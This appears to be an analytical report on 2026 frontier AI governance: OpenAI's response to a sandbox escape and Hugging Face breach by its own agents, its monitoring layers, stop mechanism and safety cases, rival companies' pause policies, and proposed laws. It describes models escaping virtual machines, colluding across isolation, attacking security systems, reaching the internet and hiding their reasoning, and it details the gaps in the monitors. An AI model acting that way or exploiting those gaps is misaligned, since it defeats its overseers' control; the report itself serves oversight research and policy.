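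Since the incident, OpenAI has said that it "should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models". It had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which was employees' use of its best models and its main training runs. Constantin reports, citing OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the company wasn't monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do.

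An internal research model carried out most of the attack. OpenAI had no plans to release it, so a check that applied only before release would not have covered it. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its products at the time would have prevented the incident. If that is right, the internal model had weaker safeguards than the products customers were using.

Better detection might not have been enough either. By May 26, a team at OpenAI had noticed that models in testing had reached the open internet. The company has since admitted that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

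Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes the attack as the first in a series of reports of misbehaviour from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. InfoCom reports that models had been breaking into outside systems for months to look for answers to training tasks. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California alleges in a lawsuit against OpenAI that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

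The number of known incidents at a company depends partly on how hard the company looks for them. OpenAI now searches for such cases itself, and any employee can propose one for publication. A company that did neither could list fewer incidents even if its problem were worse.

### Three stages, three sets of protections

OpenAI now divides a model's life into three stages. A safety review must approve both the model and its safeguards before the model can move to the next stage.

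| Stage | Who uses the model | What it can reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Tools and a stored copy of parts of the web | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees, for ordinary work | The live internet, internal messages, source code and company infrastructure | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers and the public | Whatever users connect it to | Alignment, classifiers and investigation afterwards |

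During research, OpenAI can't yet trust a model to behave well, so it limits what the model can access. Sandboxes restrict the model's privileges, virtual machines separate the work from the underlying computer, and network boundaries cut the whole cluster off from the internet. Under rules OpenAI described in August, one compromised component must not be enough to give a model unauthorised access to the internet.

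OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes how the company trains its most advanced models without live internet access. OpenAI has built what it calls an "offline world" of saved web pages, so that models can practise browsing without accessing live websites.

OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models attack the barriers. The models escaped the virtual machines and passed messages between agents that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws and added checks for unauthorised cooperation. OpenAI found these flaws before a model in training did, but the results also show that the system had flaws even after its redesign. If the barriers passed the same tests now, that would be weaker evidence that they could contain a more capable model, which might find other flaws.

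Isolation makes research harder. An OpenAI security engineer explained in September that training uses many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers keep building and changing the environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued before the October announcement that cutting data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them. He doubted that the safety benefit would justify this for a company acting alone. The stored web pages let models still learn to use the web, but they don't help staff who need other outside resources.

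Training offline also means that many models will now first access the live internet during internal deployment, when they gain access to OpenAI's messages and code as well. OpenAI calls this a large change in risk. Before allowing this access, the company tests whether the model tries to get around safety restrictions, and replays records of real coding work to see how the model would behave. It also applies the same classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons that it uses in its public products. Employees who use its coding tool, Codex, generally have to turn on Auto-Review, which sends risky actions back to the user.

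One of OpenAI's alignment tests gives a model the hardest tasks from the evaluation that led to the July attack, along with an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests. Astra, which OpenAI has since classified as Critical for cybersecurity, never did. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI had trained Astra with a particular focus on staying within its authorised scope, and a model that recognised the test might behave better in it than elsewhere.

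After release, OpenAI has to protect against users who want Astra to cause harm. It also monitors Astra for actions the model takes without authorisation. The monitoring used after release can pause a conversation, but it doesn't routinely pass cases to OpenAI's staff. Some business customers have agreements that prevent OpenAI from keeping their data, which can leave the monitor with less context.

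### Watching a run and stopping it

OpenAI's monitoring works in layers, and each layer uses more computing power on fewer cases. Probes first check the model's internal activity for worrying patterns. A second model then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If this model also flags the case, an investigating agent examines the full history and can run code to reconstruct what happened. For sensitive work, a last automated check compares the agent's transcript with network records before anyone gets an alert.

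The probes may not recognise unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the traffic they don't flag to the next layer. If the probes miss some kind of misbehaviour completely, the sample has a 5% chance of including any one instance of it. If the model does it 60 times and each instance is sampled independently, the chance of including at least one rises to about 95%. Random sampling is therefore useful for discovering repeated misbehaviour, but it can't be relied on to prevent a single irreversible act.

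In August, OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting concerning activity. If the alert concerned a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. The two steps could take an hour in total, which is short compared with the 13 hours in which the agents did much of the damage in July.

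The hour depends on someone being available to respond. Because of false alarms, only alerts from OpenAI's most advanced training can reach staff at any time. Alerts from other work reach them only during office hours, if at all. A breach as fast as July's could be mostly over by the next morning. OpenAI is working on a system that would automatically pause activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

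In November OpenAI also introduced a central way to stop work, which it describes in *Control Room*. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that each research job gets an identification number, and that the software producing the model's output checks whether the job still has permission to run. The output stops within 35 seconds after someone withdraws permission, and it also stops if Control Room fails. Researchers constantly write and change their own programs, so OpenAI put this check in a part of the system that all the programs share.

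This monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it covers, although the figure varies a lot between kinds of work. If the monitored work accounted for half of OpenAI's computing, monitoring would add 10% to the company's total computing needs. The overhead may fall, as it did for Anthropic's misuse classifiers, whose later versions needed far less computing power. But an agent may work for hours, and a monitor that has to understand a long sequence of actions will probably still need more computing power than one that screens a single answer.

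The computing figure excludes engineering work and lost time. OpenAI says its new security standards have brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first, which reduced one of the more harmful effects of the delay.

### A safety case for a training run

On September 28, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, rewarding successful behaviour. The company's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which models misbehave.

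By November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. Control Room enforces the rule by linking each job to its case. This requirement is stronger than the one in the 2025 Preparedness Framework because it applies even to models that haven't reached the Critical threshold.

It is less clear how good the arguments have to be. In September, OpenAI still called full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. The documents researchers attach to their jobs may therefore fall well short of a complete argument.

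A safety case for training also has to account for changes in the model during the run. An argument based on what the model can't do may become false before training ends. A safety case for release can largely avoid this problem because testers can examine the model that people will use. During training, OpenAI has to rely on forecasts, repeated tests, or barriers that would hold against a more capable model than the one it started with.

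### How well the monitoring works

To test the new system, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July with the current monitors switched on. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes its staff would have had time to stop them.

The replay shows that the monitors can recognise the attack OpenAI built them to catch, but not how well they would detect a different one. The agents in the recording also weren't running under these monitors, and a model that knew about them might act differently or reveal less in its written reasoning. The replay also doesn't show that staff would have responded correctly to an alert. In May, people at OpenAI had seen a warning sign, but the attack still happened.

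An incident on September 20 is better evidence because it involved a live model and OpenAI had not prepared the case for the monitors. A model in training reached an outside chatbot from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. Business Today reports that the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

But the job ran for about two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. Much of the July attack took 13 hours, so this was almost a fifth of that time. It was also much longer than the half hour that staff are supposed to have for the most serious alerts. The slow part was deciding what to do. Control Room can't speed up that decision, because its 35 seconds begin only after someone or something has ordered a stop. OpenAI now stops a job automatically when it detects that a model has reached the internet, which should help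 with this kind of breach.

A single success is also weak evidence of how many escapes the monitors miss. If they caught only one in ten and nobody discovered the others, OpenAI would still know only about escapes that the monitors had caught. OpenAI tests the monitors with simulated attacks and artificial transcripts, but it hasn't published detection rates. It says that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those based on two other versions of GPT-5.6, partly because it had tuned the instructions for Sol.

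METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the monitoring system OpenAI used before it expanded monitoring after July. They found several gaps, and estimated that about 10% of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor between May and July might have gone unreviewed. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the problems. The findings are a reason to want a new review, but they don't show that the current system is equally weak, because the reviewers didn't assess the later changes.

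Some of that checking has begun. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four outside organisations. METR will examine alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research, another of the four, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will test, among other things, whether models have tried to subvert safeguards during internal use and whether the monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

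OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. METR's staff at Anthropic have access much closer to that level.

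Even good monitors could become less reliable as models improve. They depend partly on the models' written reasoning, and a model that loses rewards when its reasoning reveals misconduct may learn to hide that reasoning instead of behaving better. OpenAI therefore doesn't reduce a model's reward when the monitors flag something during training. This helps keep the reasoning informative, but OpenAI has to find other ways to train the misconduct away. The company also says advanced models, including Astra, have gained more control over what their written reasoning reveals.

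### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic has a broader but less specific plan, which it calls "eyes on everything", to log all critical AI development work and search the records with AI. It wants the search to find threats from staff and models, as well as training methods or data that conflict with its constitution, the published description of how its models should behave.

Such records would cover dangers that OpenAI's monitoring of agents might miss, such as an employee who quietly changes a model's training data. They would be especially useful for reconstructing slow sabotage. But Anthropic's policy sets no time limit for an alert or for stopping a run, and a log doesn't stop a fast attack unless something acts on it. Anthropic calls the items in its safety roadmap public goals rather than hard commitments. It has already limited its newest models' access to the open internet,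 a step it took about two weeks before OpenAI announced its own restriction.

Google DeepMind ties its rules for internal use more closely to capability thresholds. In their 2025 post on the company's framework, Flynn and colleagues extended safety case reviews beyond public launches to large internal deployments of models that reach the thresholds for automated AI research. When a model reaches the lower capability level for stealth, Google can add monitoring of its reasoning. A model that was very good at hacking but mediocre at research apparently wouldn't need a safety case until Google wanted to release it, although it could do damage inside the company.

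A rule that applies only from a capability threshold upward also fails if the developer underestimates the model, which is why OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's August rule reduced this weakness by requiring monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, but only for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone therefore still had to judge how capable a new model was before monitoring was required.

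## What happens when safeguards are not ready

If a model reaches a threshold before its safeguards are ready, a developer has five main options. A framework may allow only some of them.

| Option | What the developer does | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Ends training or use until the safeguards exist | Anthropic's promise from 2023 to February 2026 | Competitors may carry on |
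| Delay | Waits for a set period | Anthropic's move of its next training run to January | The period may end before the safeguards are ready |
| Release in part | Keeps the riskiest abilities for vetted users | OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Mythos | Someone may get past the restrictions |
| Proceed because rivals have | Accepts weaker safeguards once a rival's model makes the same harm possible | A clause in OpenAI's 2025 framework | Every company can point to another |
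| Rewrite the rule | Changes the threshold or the required safeguard | Anthropic's exclusion of insiders in May 2025 | Outsiders can't easily tell a correction from a retreat |

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The policy always had an escape clause, as Williams and Freund point out, though many readers took it as an unconditional promise to pause. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

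The 2024 edition of Anthropic's policy went much further, allowing the company to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. If it did so, Anthropic said it would invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

Before it rewrote its policy in February 2026, Anthropic started from strong future safeguards, which it could weaken if competitors didn't match them. It now starts from the protections it already has and promises stronger ones only if competitors adopt them or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes three situations in which the company would respond to competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, those that reach the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic stated on November 10 that it had met this threshold,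 so the next table also shows whether each promise applied that month.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise | In November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will imminently have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead | Probably didn't apply, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart |
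| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Delay until its own protections match or exceed theirs | Probably didn't apply, because companies know too little about one another's safeguards |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying | Could apply at any time |

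The promise to delay applies only while a company is in the lead, which also limits how long it must delay. Suppose Anthropic is four months ahead and needs six months to finish its safeguards. After four months of delay, its lead would be gone and the promise would no longer apply, even though the safeguards would need two more months of work.

The second promise requires evidence that is hard to get. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI complains that it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Anthropic presumably has the same problem.

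None of the three promises requires a delay when competitors are close behind and their safeguards are weak or unknown, even though that situation prompted the rewrite. Five weeks later, in its April edition, Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances too, and described the change as mostly a clarification. Anthropic can publicly cite this sentence as a reason to pause, but nobody could show that the company had broken it.

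### The collective-action argument

Anthropic defends the rewrite by arguing that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. If one company pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful companies determine the pace of development, and the cautious company can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged in February that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

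Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but later viewed it more favourably. They compare three options for Anthropic. It could have kept its promise and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise but used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They prefer the third option, which was to drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks.

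They still think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, although they had already doubted that the company would ever pause. With the promise in place, going ahead would have hurt the company's reputation more. An actual pause would also have been a credible signal of danger, and might have moved governments to address the underlying problem. A Risk Report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies deployment won't get the same reaction.

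They also argue that Anthropic could instead have made easily kept promises that don't depend on anyone else, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. They say that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should also push harder for regulation. They worry that other companies will copy the retreat but not the new reports.

Amodei still says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find this out. The objection matters more now that the written promise is gone, because nobody outside the company can check whether the conditions for stopping have been met.

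The events of autumn 2026 support Anthropic's argument in one respect, since competitors did carry on. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), while Anthropic was holding back its next training run. But OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down without an agreement, and both remained among the leading developers. A company can evidently wait for weeks on its own and keep its place, but nobody has tested whether it could do so for six months.

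Large spending commitments make a long pause less likely. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade and cannot cancel about 80% of it. That averages about $1 billion a week. Anthropic can still use the computers to serve customers while it delays a training run, but it needs new models to sell to cover such bills.

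### Each company's share and the total

OpenAI's framework has had a clause about rivals since April 2025. If another company develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, on four conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed what the other company did.
- It judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
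- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards stronger than the other company's.

OpenAI's wording is stricter than Anthropic's 2024 clause because it requires another company to act first. Under Anthropic's clause, a rival only had to be about to pass a threshold, so two companies could each have used it to justify releasing a dangerous model because the other was about to.

Both clauses rely on marginal risk, the risk that one company adds to what others have already made possible. This reasoning can be correct for each company separately and still lead to a bad result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 1% if no company offers a certain ability and 3% if one or more do, because attackers use whichever model is available. If three companies offer the ability, each can truthfully argue that withdrawing its model would change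 nothing, so its marginal risk is zero, even though the three together have tripled the chance of an attack.

Total risk can also grow in small steps. If each new release raises the existing risk by 10%, every developer can say it added little, but the risk is 2.6 times its starting level after ten releases and 6.7 times after 20. OpenAI's clause on rivals has no fixed baseline like the 2021 one OpenAI uses for capabilities. Its condition on overall risk compares the world after a change with the world just before it, so OpenAI could meet the condition many times in a row.

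A rule that companies keep their safeguards stronger than a competitor's prevents a race to the bottom among those that follow it, because none of them may be the first to weaken its safeguards. But one careless developer that doesn't follow the rule is enough to lower the minimum for everyone.

Marginal risk still matters. If anyone can download a dangerous model for free, stricter filters on a similar commercial model will annoy researchers and stop few attackers. A developer therefore needs to report both the total risk and the risk it adds. Anthropic's Risk Reports assess both, so the company can say publicly that the industry's risk is too high even when it decides to continue.

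### What the companies did in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic slowed their work at least five times between August and November.

| Announced or reported | What the company did | Did a written threshold require it? |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new controls | Largely, because it couldn't rule out the Critical level |
| August 18 | OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold | Only in part, because the pause also followed the Hugging Face attack |
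| Late September | OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | No |
| September 28 | OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No |
| November 30 | Anthropic disclosed a delay in training, a hold on releases and a 14-day wait | No |

The pause on August 7 comes closest to the original if-then idea. OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for a halt to further development at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI applied stricter controls to Astra before confirming the model's level, and began releasing it two days after confirmation. By then OpenAI had described new safeguards in separate publications, but it hadn't added a standard for Critical models to the framework. OpenAI acted because of the threshold, but then decided for itself which safeguards were adequate.

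Axios reported in August that the two-week pause covered reinforcement learning aimed at deployment. OpenAI restarted its largest planned run on August 28.

The September pause was broader. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that it followed an internal model's unauthorised access to the internet. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, adds that an agent leaked users' images by using a public chatbot, and mentions unauthorised access to government websites. OpenAI later said that the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. At the end of November, TechCrunch was still asking the company whether the pause had ended.

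That uncertainty is typical of a discretionary pause. OpenAI could act quickly on a danger that its framework doesn't cover. But it had published no condition for ending the pause, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had solved the problem or was just unwilling to wait any longer.

OpenAI's capability thresholds don't cover every reason to withhold a model. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on September 28 that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. That fault concerns what the model tends to do, while the thresholds cover only what a model is able to do, so a model could be less safe to release than its predecessor without being more capable. OpenAI's framework lists undermining safeguards as a research category but sets no threshold for it, so the company had to rely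 on its own judgement.

Anthropic's actions in November were also discretionary, because its policy doesn't require a delay when the company meets its threshold for automated AI research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic had also delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model.

According to Constantin, Anthropic used the time to reassign people. In recent months it had moved dozens of technical staff from its core capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others were following, including several of its most senior capability leads. The reassignments may matter more than the six weeks, because the people who would otherwise have made the next model stronger are now working on its protections.

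After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic waits 14 days before using it in research meant to improve the capabilities of later models. Safety research is exempt. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says it may get longer.

### What the law requires

Companies that set their own thresholds can also change them. The laws now in force or about to take effect make this harder, but they still let companies decide what the thresholds are.

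California's SB 53 applies its main duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn more than $500 million a year. They must write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they define the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and how they apply safeguards. The law defines how much harm counts as catastrophic, but leaves developers to decide which capabilities are dangerous and what safeguards those capabilities require.

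A developer can still change its framework, but it must publish any material change and its reasons within 30 days. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic's reported computing commitments of $1 billion a week equal $1 million about every ten minutes, so the fine alone is a weak deterrent. A public finding that a company had broken its own safety rules would probably hurt it more.

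New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also works mainly through frameworks that companies write for themselves.

The European Union's AI Act goes somewhat further by requiring developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that determines who has these duties but doesn't measure what the model can do.

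A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply. Companies that sign it have to define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities and decide in advance how much risk is acceptable. They promise to go ahead only if the risk meets the standard they set themselves, which is the kind of promise Anthropic dropped from its main policy. The European Commission can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it for refusing.

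A legal duty to follow one's own framework also depends on which document it covers, so a company that broke only its better-known policy might not have broken the law. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework serves the same purpose. Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's separate document as evidence that companies will write one version for the law and another "for real". There are also innocent reasons for having two, since Californian and European law define harms that the companies' main frameworks leave out.

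No US federal law sets capability thresholds or requires developers to pause. In *The Myth of Inevitability*, Rubenstein (2026) argues that states have a political opportunity and a moral duty to protect their citizens unless Congress acts.

### Amodei's wait and the power to block

In his November 30 essay, Amodei asked Congress to pass a law that would take several of these decisions away from the companies. Developers would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model, using it internally or releasing it. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test the models. According to HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), the government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk were unacceptable, under a defined administrative process.

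The plan would also let the government block training or deployment if a model's capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in its protections, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). This is the original if-then rule with a public body to enforce it. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reports that Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can mostly exceed.

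The most specific part is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new frontier model to improve later ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from accelerating out of control.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests waiting periods in a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

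A rough calculation supports their point. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes six more generations of Claude after self-improvement takes off. Even if all capability research stopped during every wait, six waits would add the following delays.

| Length of each wait | Total for six generations |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days |
| 60 days | 360 days |
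| 90 days | 540 days |

Only the 90-day wait clearly reaches Amodei's year or two, and research wouldn't really stop. Häggström considers Anthropic's 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Andrew Yoon of the safety organisation CivAI makes a similar objection to the longer waits. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that he told TechCrunch the industry could still get dangerously close to full self-improvement.

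These objections are convincing if the aim is to postpone superintelligence. But the wait would also give people time to examine a model before it helps to build the next one. Sixty days of testing could be valuable even if the total delay were short, provided that testers can find what they are looking for in that time and someone can act on it. A law would also have to define when a model "advances the frontier". Otherwise a company could make many small updates and treat none of them as a new model.

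Other critics accept the goal but doubt that case-by-case approval can work. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will be. They fear that companies would continue much as before, but with official approval. Weaknesses in current tests make this a serious problem, especially for loss of control. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would avoid this problem with a bill that permanently bans superintelligent AI and pauses advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules, although the ban would still require a test for superintelligence.

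Other critics make the opposite complaint, that the plan would do too much. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, attacked an earlier version in August as a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes his prediction that models would wait in line for tests while China moved ahead, and that the largest companies would come to control the regulator. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about the officials who could switch it off. HotAir adds that many likely evaluators have financial or personal ties to Anthropic's circle.

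Those ties are a stronger reason for strict rules on conflicts of interest than for having no evaluators. The queue is a real drawback, and nobody has estimated how long it would be. Amodei's wait restricts only the use of a model to build its successors, so developers could at least prepare the model for release in the meantime.

Anthropic's lobbying is harder to reconcile with the essay. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI agrees with many of the proposals but says that Anthropic has promoted only one federal bill, which contained almost none of them. *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026) quotes Politico's description of the bill's October draft, under which the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. "Imminent"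 would probably exclude a model that slowly corrupts its successors' training, which is one of the dangers Anthropic worries about most. Bullock expects the company to keep opposing strong laws. He says an easy way to prove him wrong would be to write the bill that Amodei describes and see whether Anthropic supports it.

### OpenAI's shared limits

OpenAI proposed limiting how capable models may become, rather than how soon companies may use them. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested on November 22 that developers agree not to pass a common limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). On November 30, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, extended the proposal to a series of thresholds, each requiring proof of adequate safeguards. The limits could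 rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve.

Pachocki would base the limit mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower values meaning better predictions. *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures as log-perplexity. Assuming natural logarithms, a value of 0.76 corresponds to a perplexity of e⁰·⁷⁶, or about 2.1. On average, a model with that perplexity is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between 2.1 equally likely tokens.

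| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Model that began solving open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

The remaining distance to that range is 0.06 to 0.08, about the same as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so a limit there could affect models that are already close to it.

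A single number is much easier to check than a word such as "significantly", if everyone measures it the same way. At present they don't, and outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its private code. A common measure would need text that no participating company had trained on. Pachocki also acknowledges that nobody knows the lowest value a model can reach.

Perplexity doesn't measure the gains from step-by-step reasoning, so a company could also stop just short of the perplexity limit and keep improving its models by training them to reason for longer. OpenAI would combine perplexity with other tests, which could fix this problem but would bring back the disputes over what those tests mean.

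The condition for passing the first limit is also vague. Pachocki's example of what could meet it is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. OpenAI doesn't say how reliable such a system would have to be, who would judge it, how anyone would enforce the limits, or what governments would do. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) was more specific on the last two points, suggesting that the leading developers could agree to limit how fast capabilities grow each year and that an international authority should inspect the most powerful systems.

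Neither Pachocki's post nor TechCrunch's report on it mentioned any other developer that had agreed to the limit. If OpenAI were the only developer to follow it, OpenAI would be in the position that Anthropic rewrote its policy to avoid.
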